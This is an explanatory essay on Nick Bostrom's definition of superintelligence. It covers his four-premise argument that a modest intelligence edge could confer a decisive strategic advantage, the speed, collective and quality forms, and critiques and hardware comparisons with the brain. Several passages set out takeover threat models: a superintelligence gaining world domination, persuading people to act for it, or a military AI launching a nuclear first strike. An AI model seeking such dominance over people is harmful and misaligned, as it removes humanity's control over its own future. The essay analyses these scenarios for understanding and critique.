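# Superintelligence as a discontinuity: Bostrom's definition, the argument that a small edge in intelligence could be decisive, and its limits

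## Bostrom's definition and the argument built on it

Most discussion of superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". He argued that humans decide what happens to other species because human brains are somewhat better than theirs, so a machine with a much larger advantage over humans might come to decide what happens to us, possibly soon after machines first matched human intelligence. Researchers still dispute how much power greater intelligence would bring and how quickly it could arrive, which are separate questions from what goals such a machine would have.

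### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is half a century older than the book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now refers to any dramatic acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems helping to build better AI systems. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before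 the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning about design does not depend on when such a machine is built.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann's remark about ever faster technical change and tied it to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

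Vinge also compared the coming change with the rise of humans. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected machines that could run such trials much faster still to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. But he called a human-equivalent mind that merely ran fast "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years.

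Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is mostly about timing. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure, as forecast, but reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he had made clear that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

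The part of the paper that lasted is Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would follow soon after machines reached the human level. He expected AIs to help build better AIs. Faster processors would make the same AI think faster, even without new software. Funding would rise with the returns. Once an AI had mastered a field, its successors could copy the skill instead of repeating the training.

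Bostrom (2009) set out the whole argument in three pages in *Superintelligence*, his answer to the online magazine Edge's yearly question, "What will change everything?". He attributed human dominance to the human brain, listed the advantages that machines could have over it, and judged that going from human-level machines to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than reaching human level. He thought reaching human level might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that each possibility deserved some weight. His 2014 book of the same title gives the separate steps of the argument their own chapters.

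### The 2014 definition, part by part

Bostrom's phrase "any intellect" leaves open what the mind is made of and where it came from. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had already listed a digital computer, a network of computers, and a human brain with extra circuitry as possibilities. He also left open whether a superintelligence has conscious experiences, and does so again in chapter 2 of the book. Consciousness might matter a great deal for how people ought to treat such a system, but it matters much less for an argument about power, since a system that plans better than its rivals has that advantage whether or not it is conscious.

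In the 1998 paper, Bostrom used the word "intellect" to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Chapter 3 of his later book makes more room for groups. It describes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and the collective form is a system of many minds that is jointly far more capable than any such system today.

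"Greatly exceeds" sets the margin. A gifted physicist exceeds most people at physics but is not a superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't specify how far beyond the physicist a system would have to be. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers had defined "AI++" as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that even this margin would need a rigorous scale of intelligence. Without one, "greatly" can pick out clear cases but not a boundary, so careful observers could disagree about whether a particular system had crossed it.

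A chess engine does not meet Bostrom's definition because it does not outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest." His example in chapter 2 is Deep Fritz, which plays chess far better than people do but cannot do anything else, such as draft a contract or work out why a bridge fell down. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the same point about most AI of the time, which was superhuman on narrow tasks but had no general intelligence. The word "virtually" allows for a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes trivial domains.

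Breadth matters to the argument because people can work around an opponent that is strong in only one field. A narrow system could still do enormous damage, even if it could not run anything afterwards. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who reviewed the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, imagined a narrow military AI with access to nuclear missiles launching a first strike.

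Current AI systems fall somewhere between Deep Fritz and a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. They cover many subjects, but unevenly. Outlook India, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes general-purpose systems that solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Such a system may far exceed people in some fields and still lack the breadth the definition requires.

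### Other uses of the word

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for an AI system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains. The boundary between the two is blurred, because a machine that only matched people at its weakest tasks would probably be well ahead of them at arithmetic and recall. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

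The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does. In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or optimal. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. Yudkowsky does not assume that a superintelligence knows everything. It could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but a human should not be able to predict whether its estimate will be too high or too low. Under this definition, if people can reliably find a better plan for achieving a system's goal than the one it chose, that is evidence that the system is not superintelligent.

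Campaigners have adopted a meaning close to Bostrom's. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. The accompanying text describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

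Company executives use the term more loosely. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is stricter than Bostrom's definition about breadth but does not specify by how much. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had something larger in mind when he wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams quotes him on the danger of losing control of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", though he did not explain how that multiple would be measured.

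The US government's official definition of superintelligence has almost nothing in common with the others. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new terms cover whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. It doesn't compare these systems with humans, and it seems broad enough to include the chess program Deep Fritz.

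This may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline in late November 2026. Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* adds that the definition is meant to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", which fits a moving description better than a fixed threshold. Both senses are in use in Washington. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems and, separately, to pause advanced AI temporarily. Treating the two separately would make little sense if "superintelligence" covered all AI.

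| Source | Compared with whom | By how much | How broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any human, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field |
| Chalmers (AI++), 2010 | The most intelligent human | As far as that human exceeds a mouse | Intelligence as a whole |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
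| Yudkowsky | All humans | A significant margin, or perfect performance | All cognitive domains |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Zuckerberg | Human intelligence | Any margin | Every way |
| US executive order, 2026 | Nobody | No margin | Anything the law calls AI |

From here on, "superintelligence" has Bostrom's 2014 meaning.

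### The argument in four premises

Bostrom makes his case across the preface and chapters 3 to 6 of the book, not in a numbered list. Its parts fit together as follows.

1. Humans dominate other animals through a modest advantage in general intelligence, which compounded over generations.
2. Machines can exceed human brains by a far larger margin.
3. An edge of this kind can decide who controls events.
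4. The passage from human level to far beyond it may be short or abrupt.

Therefore the first superintelligence, or whoever directs it, might gain a dominant position.

The premise about human history comes from the preface, where Bostrom credits "our modest advantage in general intelligence" with language, technology and complex social organisation, and adds that the advantage compounded because each generation built on the achievements of earlier ones. He is claiming both that brains rather than muscles were the cause and that the advantage was small. A small difference in minds with an enormous difference in results suggests that a larger difference in minds could have larger results still. Bostrom had given a reason for thinking the difference small in 1998, when he argued that human brains pulled ahead over a relatively brief stretch of evolution, too brief for much new machinery to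 develop, so a few simple changes may account for most of the difference.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also attributes human power to cognitive abilities, but to abilities that people use collectively and with the culture and technology they inherit. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which challenges the value of general intelligence, uses the term "standard narrative" for the view that this intelligence is evolution's most powerful adaptation and the reason humans dominate.

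The premise about machines is a claim of possibility, so it doesn't require anyone to know yet how to build such a machine. Bostrom argues for it in chapter 3. Carlsmith's shorter version is that the brain is limited in its number of cells, energy, signalling speed and memory, and that other possible systems need not share those limits. In the Edge answer, Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. He thought better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than speed, though he found them harder to predict.

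The third premise links greater intelligence to control. Bostrom draws a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The publisher's summary of his book explains that clever brains gave people bulldozers stronger than any animal's muscles and knives sharper than any animal's teeth. A superintelligence, likewise, would not need a powerful body at the start, because it could invent technologies, plan, and persuade people to act for it. In chapters 5 and 6, Bostrom asks whether these abilities could give it a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

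The fourth premise, the subject of chapter 4, is about how long the transition from human level to far beyond it takes, which affects how much a lead matters. Suppose one laboratory's system makes the transition in a few weeks, while its nearest rival is six months behind. For most of those six months the laboratory, or the system itself, has no equal. If the transition takes thirty years, a six-month lead matters much less. A short transition need not be abrupt, since progress can be quick and still pass through every level on the way.

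This conclusion is weaker than the book's famous one, that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. To reach that, Bostrom needs further theses about the goals of a superintelligence, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of the book's reasoning, locates in chapter 7. None of the four premises is about goals. They do not require a machine that wants to improve itself, because human engineers could improve it. They also apply equally to an obedient superintelligence, in which case the company or government that gave it orders would gain the dominant position.

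The premises can fail separately, except that the step from intelligence to control relies on the claim about human history for evidence. If human dominance came mainly from accumulated culture or from cooperation in large groups, and individual brainpower played a small part, that claim would be wrong. Machines might still far exceed brains and take control by some other route. But humans are the only known case of a species that turned general intelligence into control of a planet, so without that case the step from intelligence to control would need other support.

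The exception is the premise about machines, because premises 3 and 4 depend on it. If nothing can go far beyond the human brain, there is no large edge for anyone to use and no distant level for a takeoff to reach. The premise about machines could still be true if premises 3 and 4 were false, since machines could come to far exceed brains slowly, or without gaining control of anything.

Even if the rest of the argument held, greater intelligence might not give machines control. Machines might come to far outthink people within months and still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built, or depend on humans who refuse to cooperate.

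If only the premise about speed failed, several developers would probably build similarly capable systems around the same time, and the first superintelligence would have no special position. Machines together could still end up with the standing that humans have now, which is a broader worry. Bostrom allowed for this in 2009, when he wrote that the transition might be "more gradual and multi-polar" and would matter just as much.

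## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An intellect could greatly exceed ours by being faster, by having many members, or by being better at thinking. Bostrom gives each possibility its own definition in chapter 3 of his book:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means something like several orders of magnitude.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together do vastly better than "any current cognitive system" in many very general domains.
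- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture, since nobody has met a mind smarter than the smartest humans. Bostrom describes it as at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Raw computing power doesn't explain our own lead, because elephants and whales probably have more of it than we do. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but think normally in most other ways. Ordinary talents like recognising a melody seem to need specialised circuits, so there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuits. Bostrom suggests that without the circuits for complex language, humans might have remained just another species of ape, and that gaining a new set of circuits as valuable as those would make us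 superintelligent.

### A day at 10,000 times human speed

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, one day would give it a little over 27 years of thinking time. If it never needed rest, it could do 120 years of full-time work in that day, at 2,000 hours a year. It could read a ten-hour book in under four seconds and finish a four-year doctorate in three and a half hours. At a speedup of a million, it could do more than 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour working day.

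The rest of the world would not speed up with it.

| Event | Time outside | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| Light travels a distance equal to the Earth's circumference | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes |
| A teacup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes |
| A person takes ten seconds to answer a question | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| Fast-growing bacteria divide once | 20 minutes | 4½ months |
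| A crop ripens | 100 days | 2,700 years |

(Bostrom has the teacup falling for several hours, which is too long. Even three hours would need a drop of nearly six metres.)

Such a mind would gain most in work that needs only thought, such as proofs or legal arguments. Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital objects or very small tools, since small limbs can move faster. Even digital work could involve waiting, because a calculation that takes an ordinary computer an hour would seem to the fast mind to take nearly 14 months. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that minds get good at solving problems only through slow contact with the real world, which supplies the problems. If so, a fast mind in a data centre might run out of things to learn from.

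Whether speed is a kind of intelligence is also debatable. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion. If a whole society and its machines accelerated together, the people in it would experience progress at the normal pace and might notice no explosion. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it compares the fast mind with people who have not sped up.

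### What each form could do, and what it could build

Bostrom distinguishes direct reach, meaning the problems a mind can solve as it is, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it could solve after building better minds. He doesn't give the three forms a definite ranking by direct reach, because that depends on how fast, large or clever each system is. Other things being equal, speed helps most with long sequences of steps that must be done in order. A collective does best on problems that split into parts, or that need many perspectives and skills. Quality superintelligence would probably be the most capable form, because it may be able to solve some problems that the other two can't solve in practice.

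The words "in practice" matter because a person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation by hand, including whatever a quality superintelligence does. A real person would first have to know which computation to do, and would die long before finishing it.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, noted in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do most of what a comparable collective can by doing each member's work in turn. A collective often can't do what a fast mind can. Someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

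Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach because each could in time develop the technology for the others. A fast emulation could spend subjective centuries on AI design until it found a better kind of mind. A large collective could link its members so tightly that they became a single mind. A quality superintelligence could design faster chips or make copies of itself. Bostrom says present-day humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually build any form of superintelligence, though he expects any of the three to build the others sooner than we could build one. We therefore can't infer from equal indirect reach how long the work would take, and some of it would involve factories that run at ordinary speed.

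### Hard cases

A large company resembles a collective superintelligence in that it can design an airliner, which no individual could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts the label only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserves it for systems much more powerful than current human groups. He requires such a system to vastly outstrip every current one, so no existing company can qualify. Companies can also be slow. Grace's example is the American shop chain Target, where an employee can react at once to someone stealing chewing gum, but the company may have needed months or years to work out the procedures behind that reaction.

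The scientific community, which Bostrom had already excluded in 1998, fails to qualify as a superintelligence for the same reason. In the book he counts academic communities as collective intelligences, but says that any present group would have to improve very greatly to become one. Neither a better conference format nor a 50% increase in the world's population would be enough.

Bostrom says that, on population alone, humanity today could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of 20,000 years ago, in the late Pleistocene. He estimates that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since then, and he thinks that cities, writing and printing may have added very large boosts of their own. Human brains have changed little over that time, so nearly all of the gain came from numbers, organisation and stored knowledge. He adds that a collective superintelligence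 need not be wise. It might invent most kinds of technology and still collapse because it took no precautions against a few very large risks.

Suppose a laboratory could make a million copies of an average researcher. The world already employs several million researchers, and together they are not a superintelligence, so the copies would not be one through numbers alone. Bostrom instead imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, while the million copies would include none. The copies might cooperate better than strangers because they would start with the same goals. But they would also start with the same training and blind spots, which would hurt them on problems that need different perspectives.

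A 2026 AI model that is superhuman in mathematics but unreliable elsewhere is harder to classify. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, has written that AGI or artificial superintelligence, whichever name one prefers, "is certainly here", although he grants that people still do some mental tasks better and that the world has changed little.

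Whether a system that greatly outperforms people at most tasks meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends on what the remaining tasks are. It could still qualify if it lost to people only at writing limericks, but not if it made basic errors in long projects. Running a company or a laboratory consists of long projects, so that weakness would lower its performance in most domains of interest, however good it was at mathematics.

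### Whether quantity can replace quality

Bostrom thinks that many minds are sometimes a poor substitute for one better mind. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone. He also expects adding people to help little with any problem whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check one step without the rest. Some of these problems might need concepts too complicated for any human to discover or use.

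If N researchers work independently on a problem and each has a probability p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, a million researchers have a 63% chance. When p is zero, the chance is zero however many researchers there are. Copies of one person would do worse than the formula suggests, because they would tend to fail in the same way. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among a million attempts, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for a military strategy.

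The standard economic models of research exclude the case where p is zero, because they treat researchers as amounts of a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Radford counts as 1,000 units of research labour and a first-year computer-science student counts as one, then 1,001 students do better AI research than he does. A different exchange rate changes only the number of students needed. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough students could always replace Radford. His own model separates the share of research tasks that an AI can do at all from the amount it does per unit of computing power, so extra copies help only with tasks the AI can already do.

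In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes a similar complaint about recent models in which AI does research as well as a human and only its efficiency improves. He calls the result a "labour explosion", because the number of workers grows but each worker stays as clever as before. He still finds such models useful as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

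The history of science gives some support to the doubts about quantity, though it is hard to interpret. In the comments on Grace's post, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean total output barely changed. He blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of each other's work. He had not put the analysis online, so readers could not check his counts.

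Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One asked how many times anyone expected general relativity to be invented. Another had published a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and found each later experiment much harder. Better-organised machines might escape the problem that Goetz described, but if the easy discoveries are gone, every mind faces harder problems, and more minds of the same quality may help less than a few better ones.

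Experiments with AI agents are a more direct test, because researchers can vary the number of agents and keep the model the same. Ramez Naam's autumn 2026 post *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* concluded that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less ability to solve harder ones. On hard problems, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam's comparison at 100 agents is much better supported than his comparison at a billion, which extrapolates the same curves far beyond the experiments. He says that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change.

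OpenAI's mathematical result shows that a swarm can do useful work on a very hard problem. But a few agents with much more time might have found the same solution, in which case the swarm added only speed, so the result doesn't refute Naam. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well because a proof is often easier to check than to find. Understanding AI suggests that swarms may offer a new way to turn computing power into performance, at least up to a point, but warns that they may be prone to groupthink.

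Better organisation could raise that point. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. A management researcher writing in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* had expected that people would need to design the structure of such groups carefully, but now thinks AI can learn to do this too. Naam's curves could underestimate later swarms, because they come from agents that may have been worse at working together.

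In their Science essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas question the contrast between one great mind and many ordinary ones. The three, who work on a Google research team, regard intelligence as social and plural by nature. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of group rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, for example, and a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together.

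For evidence from AI, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce something like an internal debate in which different perspectives question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard tasks improved. This is good evidence that debate is a useful way to think, but weaker evidence that more minds can replace a better one, because a single network produced all the perspectives. Bostrom could accept the finding, since he already allows that a tightly integrated collective could become a quality superintelligence. He can also answer the argument from history by pointing to ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies, and chimpanzees, which have had intensive training from humans. Neither shows most of the abilities that people have even in small, isolated bands, so some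 of the human advantage must lie in the individual brain.

### Whether intelligence has a single order

Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity that must be either above or below the human level. James Fodor had made a more detailed objection in his 2018 forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. He argued that Bostrom switches between three meanings of "intelligence" as his argument requires: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning.

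Fodor's main example is self-improvement. In the broad sense of the word, a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, because designing AI is one of the things people do. But an equation in which intelligence grows in proportion to its current level needs a single quantity, and Fodor sees none if intelligence is a set of separate abilities. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. This is mathematically sound, since several quantities can increase each other's growth. However, progress could stall as soon as one necessary ability stopped improving, so Fodor's objection still weakens the case for a fast takeoff.

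François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By his standard, a program that became a chess champion after millions of games might rank below a child who picks up a new game in ten minutes. Bostrom's definition is based on performance, so a slow learner could count as a superintelligence if its training had covered nearly everything. It would lose that status if important new fields kept appearing and people learned them first.

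Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that does put all agents in one order. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

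Hutter later called this the most suitable notion of intelligence for questions about superintelligence. But it is difficult to apply, because no program can calculate K in general and K's value depends on the programming language. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things. The formula also doesn't account for speed, because the agent and the environment take turns. A person and an emulation of that person running 10,000 times faster would get the same score, so by this measure Bostrom's speed superintelligence would be no more intelligent than we are.

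Bostrom's definition doesn't need such a score. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, she wins under any sensible points system. Likewise, a system that beat people in nearly every domain would score higher than them under almost any weighting of the domains. We can agree that Einstein and Mozart were both more intelligent than a mouse without deciding which of the two was more intelligent.

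This reply answers the objection about order but doesn't explain "greatly". A lead in chess is measured in rating points and a lead in translation might be measured in errors avoided, with no way to convert one into the other. Some tasks also have a ceiling, so nobody can greatly exceed a careful adult at adding two small numbers. Bostrom concedes in chapter 3 that his wording is "still quite vague", and there he uses a higher standard than usual, comparing superintelligence with the best human minds. One could try to measure "greatly" by asking how many skilled people, working for how long, would match the system in each domain. This might work for a speed superintelligence. For a quality superintelligence there may be no such number, because on some problems no group of people would ever match the system, however large the group or however long it worked.

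A reader who thinks "greatly" has no clear meaning could still worry about how much power a machine might gain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. It cites groups of people who exploited fairly small leads in science or strategic planning. On that view, which abilities a machine leads in matters much more than its overall intelligence.

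## Advantages of machine hardware and software over the brain

Premise 2 is that machines can exceed human brains by a far larger margin than the one that separates us from other animals. This could mean only that physics allows such minds, that engineers can build one somehow, or that they can build one with the methods AI companies already use. The best-known figures in the debate, such as the speed of a transistor, directly support only the claim about physics.

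Bostrom supports the premise with ten advantages that digital minds could have, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list from his 2014 book. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers many of the same advantages and adds human reasoning errors that a machine might avoid.

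### Bostrom's five hardware advantages

Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a 2-gigahertz processor runs two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. At the speed of neurons, anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. Many important algorithms need far more steps than that and can't be split into parts that run in parallel. Bostrom imagines a mind that recognises patterns as well as the brain does and can also run long calculations internally.

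Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons over a distance, transmit at up to 120 metres per second, while machines can send signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Axon speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal has to get from any part of the brain to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, it can travel at most 60 centimetres each way, so the brain has to fit inside a sphere 60 centimetres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system under the same time limit could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

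A machine can't fully benefit from both greater speed and greater size at once. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is close to the best that conventional hardware can do, points out that the fastest signals travel about 10 centimetres per step in a brain and about the same distance per clock cycle in a computer. A machine running at full chip speed therefore has to be about as compact as a brain for all its parts to stay in step. In a machine the size of a dwarf planet, signals would be delayed about as much as they are in a brain.

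Machines can also have more parts. The human brain has slightly fewer than 100 billion neurons, and the skull, the food supply and the need for cooling all make it hard to add more, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, argues that the birth canal held back the evolution of larger brains, because a wider one would have made it harder to walk upright. Engineers, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. But more parts don't guarantee more ability. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has nearly twice as many neurons as humans in its neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

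Whether machines have more memory than the brain depends on what one counts. People can hold about four or five items in working memory. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's RAM, but he thinks a mind with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that people have to work out slowly. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate of one billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far less than a cheap phone holds. Cannell multiplies 200 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by about five bits each and gets 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. His figure is a million times larger because it is an estimate of how much the connections could store, while the lower one is an estimate of how much a person remembers. Machines can clearly store more facts than people can, but a machine that had to reproduce all the brain's connections would need the larger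 amount of storage.

Bostrom's last hardware item combines several advantages. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a machine needs fewer redundant parts to correct for noise. Brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decline permanently after a few decades. Chips also fail, but a program can move to another chip. Engineers could connect millions of extra sensors to a machine, or rearrange some kinds of hardware to suit a new task.

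### Why a faster switch doesn't mean a faster mind

The brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many of them at once. By one common estimate, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross its synapses each second. A single processor core running at 2 gigahertz, with one operation per cycle, performs 2 × 10⁹ operations per second. By this count the brain is ahead by a factor of between 5,000 and 500,000, even though each neuron is ten million times slower than the core. AI chips have narrowed the gap by also doing many thousands of operations at once.

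Parallel hardware has its own limit, which Sotala explains with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times faster than one, and a million do hardly any better, because the remaining 5% still has to happen one step at a time. Sotala notes that extra processors may still let a mind tackle a larger problem in the same time, for instance by considering more options before it decides.

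Energy also limits speed. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 10 in Cannell's calculations. He estimates that an artificial brain with equally efficient parts would need power in proportion to its speed, so it would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. If it were the size of a brain, the faster version would become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

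Such a machine could be spread out to keep it cool, but longer wires use more energy and cause longer delays. At a speedup of a thousand, there is plenty of room to spread out, since a signal moving at half the speed of light covers 150 metres in each step. At a speedup of a million, it covers only 15 centimetres. By Cannell's rule, the emulation in the previous section that ran 10,000 times faster than a person would need about 100 kilowatts, roughly the power of a family car's engine. So a very fast mind seems possible on fairly ordinary assumptions, but the ten-million-fold ratio between transistor and neuron speeds greatly overstates how fast it could be.

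### How much computation would match the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do any mental task the brain can do. An operation here is one arithmetic step on two numbers, such as a multiplication. He consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods, but gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals.

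Carlsmith starts from about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The computation needed to model whether each neuron fires falls within the same range. He thinks the computation for learning probably does too, though he is less sure. Brains also use other chemical and electrical signals, but most are slower, less precise or less common, so he expects them to add little.

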